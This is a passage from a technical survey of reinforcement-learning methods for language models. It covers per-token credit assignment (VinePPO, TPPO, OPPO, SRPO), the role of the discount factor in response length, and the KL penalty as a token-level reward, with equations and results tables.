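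This is probably because the two kinds of estimate make errors in different places. If a solution has already gone irreparably wrong, every continuation fails, so even K = 1 gives the exact value of 0. The developers found that PPO's critic often rated such prefixes as good.

### How well critics judge prefixes

The VinePPO paper checked the critic directly by taking steps from DeepSeekMath's solutions to MATH problems and sampling 256 continuations from each, enough to estimate a step's value to within about 0.03. The share of steps for which PPO's critic came within 0.05 of this estimate peaked at 65 per cent, late in training. VinePPO's estimates came that close for 70 to 90 per cent of steps throughout training. The critic's error also grew as a solution went on, while VinePPO's shrank. The paper suggests that the critic may memorise how solutions to the training problems begin and fail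 to generalise to the more varied text that follows.

Assigning credit depends most on comparing alternatives, so they also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training it did so about one time in five, as expected by chance, and it improved only slightly. Yet the critic looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. A critic can explain most of the variance by learning which problems are hard and which solutions have obviously failed, without being able to tell two plausible next steps apart.

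In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SPPO, found the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. At five points during PPO training, they had the policy write eight solutions to each of 64 training problems. They sampled 128 continuations from each of nine positions in every solution, at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of its length. They then checked whether the critic's estimate and the sampled value moved in the same direction from one position to the next.

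The critic did so 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint, about the same as chance, and 45.91 per cent at the last, which is worse than chance. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution to an equation. The chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.992 after that claim, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

With λ = 1 such mistakes don't bias the gradient, but they mean that PPO trains a second large network that provides very little information about individual steps.

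### TPPO: each token as evidence

Wang and colleagues propose a critic with a different structure. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a prefix is the probability that the response will succeed, and each new token is a piece of evidence about that. Bayes' rule gives the update exactly:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

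The left side is the odds of success after the token. The last fraction is a likelihood ratio comparing how often the policy writes this token at this point in responses that go on to succeed and in responses that go on to fail.

In the two-token example, the prompt has a value of 0.75, so the odds of success are 3 to 1. One of the three equally likely successes (aa, ab and ba) begins with b, and so does the only failure, bb. The likelihood ratio of b is therefore 1/3, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1, a value of 0.5. This is correct because one of the two equally likely responses beginning with b succeeds.

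Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each token shifts the log-odds of success by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. The critic in TPPO (tracking-value PPO) outputs one number per token, keeps a running total, and converts the total into a probability with a sigmoid. It learns from the final outcome with a cross-entropy loss and needs no extra samples. The identity holds for the true values, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned numbers are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

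They trained two pretrained models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

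The gains over PPO were 7.0 and 8.4 points, while the other three trained methods were within about a point of each other. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the gains were smaller, at 4.1 and 2.1 points. With only one response per problem, the 8-billion-parameter model still gained 7.5 points.

It is hard to see how TPPO's critic could add eight points of accuracy when it improved so little. In a separate test with a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues trained three critics and measured how often each got the direction of change right. An ordinary critic was right 50.51 per cent of the time when trained with the usual squared error and 50.70 per cent with cross-entropy. TPPO's critic was right 52.71 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 51.67 to 53.77. During the training runs, TPPO's critic led PPO's by 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints, but mainly because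 PPO's had fallen below chance.

Part of the answer is probably that the main runs didn't depend on direction. They used λ = 1, so a token's advantage was R − V̂(s_t), and the critic helped by predicting the level of success well enough to cancel noise. On test solutions from the AIME, TPPO's estimates were closer to the sampled values than PPO's at every position. TPPO's policy gradients were also smaller, which is consistent with less noise.

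TPPO's score may also be low because every change counts equally, since a critic could be accurate on a few disastrous steps and no better than chance on the rest. But when Wang and colleagues kept only changes larger than one standard error, the score rose only to 53.94 per cent.

Over the last four checkpoints, TPPO's advantages also agreed in sign with a reference built from the sampled continuations 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did, but this is weak evidence about the critics. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the estimate is strictly in between, R − V̂ is positive for every correct response and negative for every wrong one. The reference has the same sign, except where all the continuations ended the way the response itself did. There the reference is exactly 0, so a critic counts as wrong even if it estimates 0.99 for a prefix whose continuations all succeeded. PPO's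 policy seems to have produced more of these settled prefixes. At the last checkpoint, the sampled value changed between marks in 67.6 per cent of cases for TPPO and 48.6 per cent for PPO. This 19.0-point gap is close to the 19.4-point gain in sign agreement, and the two gaps are within two points of each other at all five checkpoints.

The best evidence that TPPO's estimates carry information about single steps comes from runs at λ = 0, where a segment's credit is just the change in the critic's estimate across it. TPPO still outperformed PPO in those runs. It also outperformed an ordinary critic trained with cross-entropy, so the loss doesn't account for all of the gain. But no other group has yet had time to repeat the experiments, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

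### OPPO: scoring a response with the answer in view

The likelihood ratio in the Bayes update compares successful responses with failed ones. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, published in May, estimate it without any critic. Once the policy has written a response, their method computes the probability of each token twice, first as usual and then with the correct answer y* added to the prompt, and divides the second probability by the first:

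$$\lambda_t = \frac{\hat\pi(y_t \mid s_t, y^*)}{\hat\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

This λ_t has nothing to do with the λ of GAE. The scoring model π̂ can be the policy itself, which costs one extra pass over the response, or a stronger frozen model. If a token becomes more probable once the model knows the answer, it counts as evidence that the response is on course. Adding up the logarithms of these ratios gives a running estimate of success, and the change in that estimate is the token's advantage. To a first approximation,

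$$A_t \approx V_t (1 - V_t) \log \lambda_t$$

The factor V(1 − V) is largest when success and failure are equally likely and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. Tokens written after a solution has clearly failed therefore get almost no credit or blame.

The Bayes update in this scheme needs the token's probability in failed responses, which Li and colleagues roughly approximate with its ordinary probability, a mix of successes and failures. In the two-token example, b has a probability of 1/3 among successes and 1/2 overall, so the ratio is 2/3 instead of the correct 1/3. The odds fall from 3 to 2, and the estimated value after b is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Multiplying the value itself by the same ratio would give the correct answer, 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, but with an inexact scoring model the product could exceed 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is worst when the value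 is near one half, which is also where the formula assigns the most credit.

The method also gives up part of the original aim, because a final step forces each token's advantage to take the sign of the outcome, so that the checker's result alone determines which responses to reinforce. An algebra slip in a successful solution can therefore get less credit than the tokens around it, but never a penalty.

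Li and colleagues report gains over GRPO and two other methods on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. These were as high as 6.0 points on the 2023 AMC, a school mathematics competition, and 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME. The gains grew with response length, as we would expect if equal credit wastes more signal on longer responses.

### SRPO: restarting just before a mistake

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, May 2026) describes self-reset policy optimisation (SRPO), which restarts from one step and learns from the continuations, whereas VinePPO restarts from every step and learns only from the original response. In SRPO, the policy writes its solution as a series of marked thoughts. When a solution fails, the model itself looks for the first faulty thought. The program cuts the solution just before that thought, samples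 a group of new continuations, and compares their rewards with one another as GRPO does. The update covers only the new text, because the continuations all share the prefix and comparing them gives no information about it. The same batch also includes an ordinary GRPO group sampled from the prompt.

Choosing restart points carefully helps because the policy has little to learn at most of them. Samanta and colleagues analyse a simplified algorithm, assuming that a fraction p of states offers a clearly better action than the policy's usual one. Restarting at random wastes samples on the other states. If an oracle could pick out the improvable states, the proof would require only p² times as many samples, and the guaranteed improvement per update would be about 1/(2p) times as large. With p = 0.1, that means a hundredth of the samples and about five times the improvement. These guarantees rest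 on idealised assumptions, and the model's search for its own mistake only approximates the oracle.

Even with this approximation, SRPO beat both GRPO and a variant that restarts at random on a suite of ten benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it learned two to three times as fast as either and reached a higher pass rate. Its success depended on restarting before the error, because continuations from an error-free prefix reached the correct answer nearly twice as often as those from a prefix that contained the error.

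SRPO changes what the policy optimises. The gradient of average reward weights each prefix by how often the policy reaches it, and SRPO adds extra weight to prefixes that come just before a failure. This resembles GRPO's extra weight on prompts with very high or low success rates. The extra weight may well be useful, but it means that faster learning under SRPO does not come purely from more accurate credit.

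### Sampling cost, re-fed text and the success of equal credit

The obvious objection to VinePPO is how much text it generates to grade one response. For a ten-step solution with K = 9, the continuations add up to about 50 full solutions. With 100 steps they add up to about 450, and each solution is longer too. However, VinePPO doesn't need a critic, which takes 112 gigabytes of GPU memory with its optimiser for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the same hardware, VinePPO's iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and up to twice as long with the large one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds of the time with the large one. These tests used 2024 models on school and competition problems. For reasoning models that write many thousands of tokens, restarting from every step looks impractical, which is one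 reason to prefer methods that restart once, such as SRPO, or not at all, such as TPPO and OPPO.

Restarting a model from a stored prefix can also introduce errors. If software stores the prefix as text and tokenises it again, the tokens can differ from those the model generated. For example, a policy may have written "un" and "able" as separate tokens where the tokeniser produces the single token "unable", so the restart begins in a state the policy never reached. Storing the tokens avoids this. Small numerical differences remain because a model's probabilities depend slightly on how the software batches and rounds its arithmetic. These differences are probably minor next to the sampling noise of nine continuations, but averaging more continuations would not remove a consistent difference.

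The position of the cut also matters, because a cut in the middle of a thought may leave the model with a fragment it would treat differently from its own work in progress. Samanta and colleagues argue that their restarts cause no such shift, since the model itself marks the boundaries between thoughts as it writes. That seems right for the boundaries, but it doesn't guarantee that the tokens match.

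The strongest objection is that methods without per-token credit work so well. Li and colleagues describe GRPO as the most widely adopted algorithm for training with verifiable rewards, and in the TPPO experiments both GRPO and SPPO finished slightly ahead of PPO with an ordinary critic. These results are compatible with the argument for finer credit, because equal credit is correct on average and a developer with enough samples can tolerate its noise. But they imply that finer credit can offer only the same policy improvement from fewer samples or less computation. They also suggest that bad token-level credit works worse than equal credit.

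VinePPO, TPPO, OPPO and SRPO have each beaten GRPO in their own developers' experiments. Those experiments used different models, datasets and budgets, so their results can't be used to rank the four methods, and it is unclear whether the advantage holds for the largest models.

### What a restart adds to the one-action view

VinePPO assigns credit to individual steps even though its reward comes only at the end of a response and it has no learned critic. It does this by returning to intermediate states, which the bandit formulation leaves out. This is a counterexample to Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that there is no point in modelling partial responses when the reward comes only at the end. A learner that treats responses as unrelated arms could sample the same texts, but it would have no reason to group them by their shared beginnings, and comparing them is informative because of that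 grouping.

Continuing a response from a fixed prefix is itself a bandit problem, with the prefix as the context and the rest of the response as the single action. SRPO uses this by running GRPO, a whole-response method, from a starting point in the middle of a response. It relies on the token-level formulation to choose the starting points and treats everything after each one as a bandit problem.

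Restarts require returning to an exact earlier state. A program can easily restore a text prefix, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to the moment before. This advantage comes from the deterministic, known transitions that also make the bandit reduction possible, and it shrinks when a live user or an outside tool writes part of the text.

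## Discounting: why the discount factor is usually one

Nearly all the methods in the last two sections set the discount factor γ to 1, so they count the final reward in full however late it arrives. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, values such as 0.99 are more common. In text generation, a later reward means a longer response, so a γ below 1 gives the policy a reason to prefer some lengths to others.

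### One step, or a limited number of steps

The whole-response formulation needs no discount factor γ, since a bandit episode has only one reward. The token-level formulation has later rewards, but it can also do without a discount. Discounting is necessary when an episode may run forever, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity at γ = 1 but to 100 at γ = 0.99. A response stops at the end marker or the token limit, so its return is always finite. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that developers rarely try other values.

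Researchers also train simulated robots in finite episodes, though, and they discount anyway. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They trained PPO on simulated robots in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, with critic discount factors from 0.95 to 1. The best factor was always below 1, even though they scored the robots on undiscounted return.

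Noise is part of the explanation. A robot can collect a reward at every step, so at γ = 1 the critic has to predict a sum of up to 1,000 random terms. Discounting shrinks the distant ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a long horizon also makes it harder for the network to learn useful features. When they gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should have made its targets less noisy, performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the extra transitions mostly did not hurt performance.

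The noise argument doesn't apply to standard RLHF. The only reward comes at the end of the response, so there are no distant rewards to shrink relative to near ones. For responses of a given length, a discount multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. The argument about features could still apply to a token-level critic, but results from robots are weak evidence for that.

### γ changes the objective, λ changes the estimator

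Generalised advantage estimation, the estimator in PPO, weights each later residual by a power of the product γλ. Both γ and λ affect these weights, but only γ is part of the objective. The choice of λ biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate. With γ below 1, training can favour a different policy from the one with the highest average reward, even with an exact critic and unlimited samples.

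*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes γ = 1 with λ = 0.95 as common practice for PPO and advises developers to adjust λ rather than γ. One reason is that a discount adds error to the critic's residuals. For a token with no reward of its own, the residual is γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t). If the critic gives two successive prefixes the same value, 0.8, the residual is 0 at γ = 1 and −0.008 at γ = 0.99. The critic can remove this error only by raising its estimate by a factor of 1/γ per token, which requires it to predict how many tokens remain as well as whether the answer will be right.

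λ can affect response length too, but only through errors in the estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate stays flat along a response. The token n places before the last then gets an advantage of λⁿ(r − V̂). At λ = 0.95, most of the credit or blame falls on the last few dozen tokens, including the end marker. If the reward is lower than the critic predicted, the update makes the end marker less probable, and responses tend to grow. If the reward is higher, stopping there becomes more probable.

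Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the size of the loss. As an illustration, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. When every response earns the same reward, the exact gradient at γ = 1 is zero, so the pressure toward longer responses must have come from PPO's estimate of the gradient. That pressure should fade as the critic learns to predict −0.5, because the difference between reward and prediction then disappears.

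On problems that the model could sometimes solve, the same mechanism should shorten responses. Fatemi and colleagues continued PPO training on eight such problems, with no length term in the reward. Across four benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent, but only because of a large gain on science questions. Accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

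A developer who wants short answers can therefore get them from a biased estimator, but the trade-off between length and accuracy is then implicit. Setting γ < 1 makes the trade-off part of the objective, so the developer can calculate it.

### What a discount does to one final reward

With a single reward R at the end of a response of T tokens, the token-level objective becomes

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T-1} R\big]$$

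The final reward therefore loses value with every extra token. The table shows the discounted value of a correct answer (R = 1) at two lengths. The last column gives the success rate at which a 200-token method has the same expected discounted reward as a 1,000-token method that always succeeds.

| γ | Worth at 200 tokens | Worth at 1,000 tokens | Success rate for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
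| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.00004 | 0.03% |

At γ = 0.999, a short method that works half the time can have a higher discounted return than a long one that always works. At γ = 0.99, a common choice in robotics, a correct 1,000-token answer is worth almost nothing.

The exact gradient of this objective has a simple form. In the discounted policy gradient theorem, token t's gradient term carries the return from that token on, G_t, and an outer factor γ^{t−1} for the token's own distance from the start. With one final reward, G_t = γ^{T−t}R, so the weight is

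$$\gamma^{\,t-1}\, G_t = \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\gamma^{\,T-t} R = \gamma^{\,T-1} R$$

The position t cancels, so every token in the response gets the same weight. The whole-response estimator gives the same result if the bandit's reward is adjusted for length from R to γ^{T−1}R. With that adjustment, the two formulations remain equivalent under discounting.

In the token-level formulation, γ also discounts the KL penalty, multiplying the log-ratio at token t by γ^{t−1}. At γ = 0.999, a departure from the reference policy at token 1,000 incurs 0.37 times the penalty of the same departure at token 1. Multiplying only the final reward by γ^{T−1} leaves the penalty unchanged, so the two objectives have different optima.

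### The factor that common code leaves out

Most policy-gradient code computes G_t and omits the outer factor γ^{t−1}, so token t gets the weight γ^{T−t}R. In a correct response of 1,000 tokens at γ = 0.999, the first token gets 0.37, the 500th gets 0.61 and the last gets 1. The exact weight is 0.37 for every token. Each G_t correctly discounts for the tokens that remain after t, but without the outer factor, late tokens get too much weight relative to early ones.

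In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed eight well-known algorithms, including PPO. All the implementations omitted the factor, and only one of the eight papers acknowledged the omission. They also proved that the resulting update is, in general, not the gradient of any function.

Their counterexample has deterministic transitions and one reward at the end, so it can be read as a tiny language model. At the first token, the policy either stops, for a reward of 0, or continues. At the second, it writes either the right token, for a reward of 1, or a wrong one, for 0. One parameter, θ₁, sets the probability σ(θ₁) of continuing, and another, θ₂, sets the probability σ(θ₂) of writing the right token. The discounted objective is γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). With σ′ for the derivative of σ, the two updates are:

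| Parameter | Exact gradient | Update without the outer factor |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) | γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) |
| θ₂ | γ σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂) | σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂) |

If an update is the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ₁. For the exact gradient, both derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). Dropping the outer factor leaves the first unchanged but makes the second σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). The two then differ for every γ below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth objective.

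Omitting the factor does no harm in this example. Both components are positive, so both probabilities rise towards 1, which is the best policy for any γ above 0. The omission is also harmless whenever each prefix has its own parameters, because it then changes only how fast the policy learns at each prefix. It can do harm only when states share parameters, because the update for one state can then undo the update for another.

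Nota and Thomas built an example with γ = 0 and one parameter shared by all states. In the first state, an action earns 2 more than its alternative. In the second state, the same action earns 4 less immediately but 200 more one step later. The action is better under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, and better still under the undiscounted objective. The update without the outer factor gives full weight to the second state but leaves out the delayed 200, so the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2 and training converges to the worst possible policy under both objectives.

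A language model shares its parameters across all prefixes, so conflicts of this kind are possible. Their likely size depends on γ and response length. Without the outer factor, the last token of a 1,000-token response is weighted 2.7 times too heavily relative to the first at γ = 0.999, which is probably tolerable. At γ = 0.99, it is weighted about 23,000 times too heavily, so the start of the response, where the policy often chooses its method, has almost no influence on training.

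For robots, there is still a reason to omit the factor γ^t. At γ = 0.99, the exact update gives step 500 a weight below 0.01, so the network learns almost nothing from the later part of an episode. When omitting the factor helps, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better features, which the network learns from those later states. The exact update did better on tasks they built so that the reward changed sign partway through, which made what the network learned from late steps wrong for early ones.

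Developers can avoid this dilemma when there is one reward at the end of a response. The exact rule then gives every token in the response the same weight, so later tokens don't fade out. To implement it, developers only have to multiply the reward by γ^{T−1} before passing it to REINFORCE, RLOO or another whole-response method.

### Negative scores and shifted rewards

So far the reward has been 1 or 0, but a reward model's score can be negative, and discounting moves a negative score towards zero. At γ = 0.999, a score of −1 is worth −0.82 after 200 tokens and −0.37 after 1,000. A policy that can't write a response that scores above zero can therefore increase its return by making its bad responses longer.

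Discounting would often distort response length in practice. In InstructGPT, for example, any response that the reward model rates below the contractors' average demonstration has a negative score. Discounting the scores would push the policy towards short responses on prompts it handles well and long ones on prompts it handles badly. PPO with a checker can have the same problem. Fatemi and colleagues gave −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for a response with no answer in the required format.

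At γ = 1, the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores has no effect on the best policy, because adding a constant c to every score raises the objective by c for every policy. With a discount, the addition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T-1}(R + c)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T-1}R\big] = c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T-1}\big]$$

which depends on how long the policy's responses are. A positive c rewards short responses and a negative c rewards long ones, whatever their quality.

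Suppose a policy can write a 200-token response that scores 1 or a 1,000-token response that scores 1.5. Without a discount, the long response is better. At γ = 0.999, their discounted values are 0.82 and 0.55, so the short response is better. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't affect the comparisons that the reward model was trained on. But the scores become −1 and −0.5, and the discounted values become −0.82 and −0.18, so the long response is better again. A discount on reward-model scores is therefore meaningful only once someone has chosen a zero point. For a checker that returns 1 or 0, the natural zero point is failure.

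The same calculation shows that a baseline should be subtracted after discounting, as in γ^{T−1}R − b(x), which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Discounting the difference instead, as in γ^{T−1}(R − b(x)), is equivalent to adding a constant to the reward of every response to that prompt before discounting. Wrong answers, for which R − b(x) is negative, would then be penalized less if they were longer.

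### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

A preference for short answers can be useful, because long chains of reasoning cost time and money. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use a discount for this purpose. They start from the token-level MDP with a checker that returns 1 or 0. Let p be the policy's success rate and L the average length of its successful responses. For γ close to 1, they show that

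$$J_\gamma(\pi) = p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big) + \text{remainder}$$

where the remainder is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)² and H is the token limit. The leading term is accuracy. Length enters through a term that shrinks with 1 − γ, so for γ close enough to 1 it only decides between policies that are equally accurate. Failed responses earn 0 at any length, so the discount gives the policy no reason to shorten them.

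The approximation requires γ to be very close to 1. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the error bound is 0.005 at γ = 0.9999 but 0.5 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, the approximation gives a value of 0.001 for a 1,000-token method that is certain to succeed, although the true value is 0.37.

*Blackwell optimality*, a concept from 1962, formalizes "close enough". A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that with a checker's rewards, such a policy has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. They also prove that such policies exist when the set of policies is finite. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, but only finitely many if it always picks its most probable token, as in their tests.

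The theorem guarantees a threshold below 1 but is little help in finding it. In the example with two methods, if the 200-token method succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the certain 1,000-token method has a higher expected discounted return only when γ is above 0.99987. If the short method succeeds 99 per cent of the time, γ has to be above 0.999987. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general bound on the threshold, but it approaches 1 so quickly as the number of states grows that it is useless for a model with an astronomical number of prefixes.

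Their experiments therefore choose γ by trial. They train at several values and keep the one that gives the shortest responses without lowering accuracy on the training problems. The discount applies to the return of the whole response:

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

K is the number of tokens in the reasoning part. The reward for correct formatting is not discounted. Discounting the entire response lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

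The theory starts from tokens, but they train with GRPO, so the algorithm is a bandit method with a length-adjusted reward. The exact gradient also requires this form. The table compares the method with GRPO at γ = 1, with results averaged over three training runs and lengths given in tokens.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
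|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Two models with about 14 billion parameters, trained on harder problems, gave answers that were 14 to 43 per cent shorter on four other benchmarks. Their accuracy rose on three of these and fell slightly on the fourth. The largest gain, 10 points on the 2023 AMC, amounts to four more correct answers on a test of 40 problems.

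The experiments are good evidence that these models wrote more than they needed to, but weaker evidence that the discount itself preserves accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues selected γ to match training accuracy, and where shorter responses meant less training text, they equalized the token budgets, for example by sampling more responses for the discounted runs. In a sweep on a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

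GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the link to the theory. In a group of eight correct answers, four with 300 reasoning tokens and four with 500, γ = 0.9999 gives discounted rewards of 0.970 and 0.951. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same values it would assign if four answers were right and four wrong. On prompts that the policy always solves, the pressure toward shorter answers is therefore almost independent of how close γ is to 1. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, this pressure would shrink in proportion to 1 − γ.

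Ayoub and colleagues warn that a policy trained with a discount can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if it changes too fast. To slow the changes, they add a KL penalty towards a reference policy. They periodically replace that reference with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

### Discounting by the turn

In tasks with several turns, a developer can count time in turns instead of tokens. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of environments for training language-model agents. In one, the model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Each response is one action, and γ applies once per turn.

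They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a version of REINFORCE that standardizes returns within each batch. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns, approaching the optimum, which they give as about 5.6. (A perfect binary search takes at most six guesses.) In their sample games, the model trained at γ = 0.9 halved the range at each guess, while the model trained at γ = 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and ran out of its ten attempts.

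The same γ has a very different effect when it applies per turn instead of per token. At γ = 0.999 per turn, winning on the fifth turn is worth 0.996 and winning on the tenth is worth 0.991, so the policy has almost no incentive to win sooner. At γ = 0.9, the two are worth 0.66 and 0.39. If each turn has 1,000 tokens, a discount of 0.9 per turn corresponds to about 0.9999 per token.

The failure at γ = 0.999 can't be entirely due to the objective. With ten attempts, binary search always wins, so it is among the best policies even without a discount. The model had not learned the best policy for its objective. The lower γ probably also helped by making returns higher for quick wins than for slow ones, which gave the algorithm more to learn from.

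Liu and colleagues present the experiment as an argument against GRPO. Developers who use GRPO for several turns usually treat the whole interaction as one action, which Liu and colleagues say "effectively fixes the discount factor at γ = 1". Developers who want quick solutions then have to tune the maximum number of turns instead. However, Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO and a discount.

GRPO can use a discounted reward for a whole interaction, but it can't weight each turn differently. In an interaction of N turns with a reward R at the end, the REINFORCE variant in *GEM* gives turn t the weight γ^{N−t}R before normalisation. GRPO can't reproduce these weights because it has only one advantage for the whole interaction. But the discounted return from the start, γ^{N−1}R, is a single number, so a developer can compute it when the interaction ends and pass it to GRPO as the reward.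 Ayoub and colleagues do the same with reasoning tokens. Standard GRPO fixes γ at 1 only because it adds up the rewards without discounting them.

The single weight γ^{N−1}R matches the exact gradient more closely than the algorithm in *GEM* does, because it includes the outer factor γ^{t−1}, which that algorithm omits. If the environment also gives rewards along the way, the discounted sum from the start is still a correct weight on average, but it should be noisier than the return from each turn onward, because it credits each turn with rewards that arrived earlier.

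## Rewards and penalties attached to single tokens

The reward model gives its score at the end of the response, but PPO applies the KL penalty at each token. In the token-level formulation, even standard RLHF therefore has rewards before the final token, and some developers have added more informative ones.

### The KL penalty as a token reward

PPO gives token t the reward

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

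Ahmadian and colleagues object that the log-ratios mean little before the response is complete, which is one of their reasons for treating the response as one action. A single log-ratio is a poor guide to quality. Suppose that in the two-token example the policy writes a first with probability 0.8, while the reference policy gives each token probability 0.5. With β = 1, the policy gets a penalty of 0.47 for writing a and a bonus of 0.92 for writing b. The token b is the worse start, and it gets a bonus only because the policy now writes it less often than the reference policy does.

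But the penalty is part of the objective, and it splits exactly over the tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses the identity, valid at γ = 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Each term on the right is the KL divergence between two complete next-token distributions, so it is never negative. For the first token in the example it is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. The log-ratio of the sampled token is a noisy estimate of this number, which software can compute directly because a language model outputs the probability of every next token.

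*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) instead splits the penalty into two parts. The first, β log π_ref(y_t | s_t), rewards tokens to which the reference policy assigns high probability. The second, −β log π(y_t | s_t), is an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several tokens. The first part doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so it is an ordinary token-level reward function. The reference policy therefore scores every token, while the reward model scores only the finished response.

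### The best penalised policy

With the penalty included, the best policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

This takes the reference policy, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and putting this into the penalised objective for the prompt, J_x(π), gives

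$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The last term is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimal policy, with value β log Z(x).

This solution belongs to the bandit formulation, because it gives probabilities of whole responses. To turn it into a rule for single tokens, define the *soft value* of a prefix as

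$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\big|\; y \text{ begins with } y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big]$$

For the prompt alone this is β log Z(x), and for a complete response it is r(x, y). The probability that π* continues a prefix with a given token is the share of the prefix's total weight that passes through that token, which works out as

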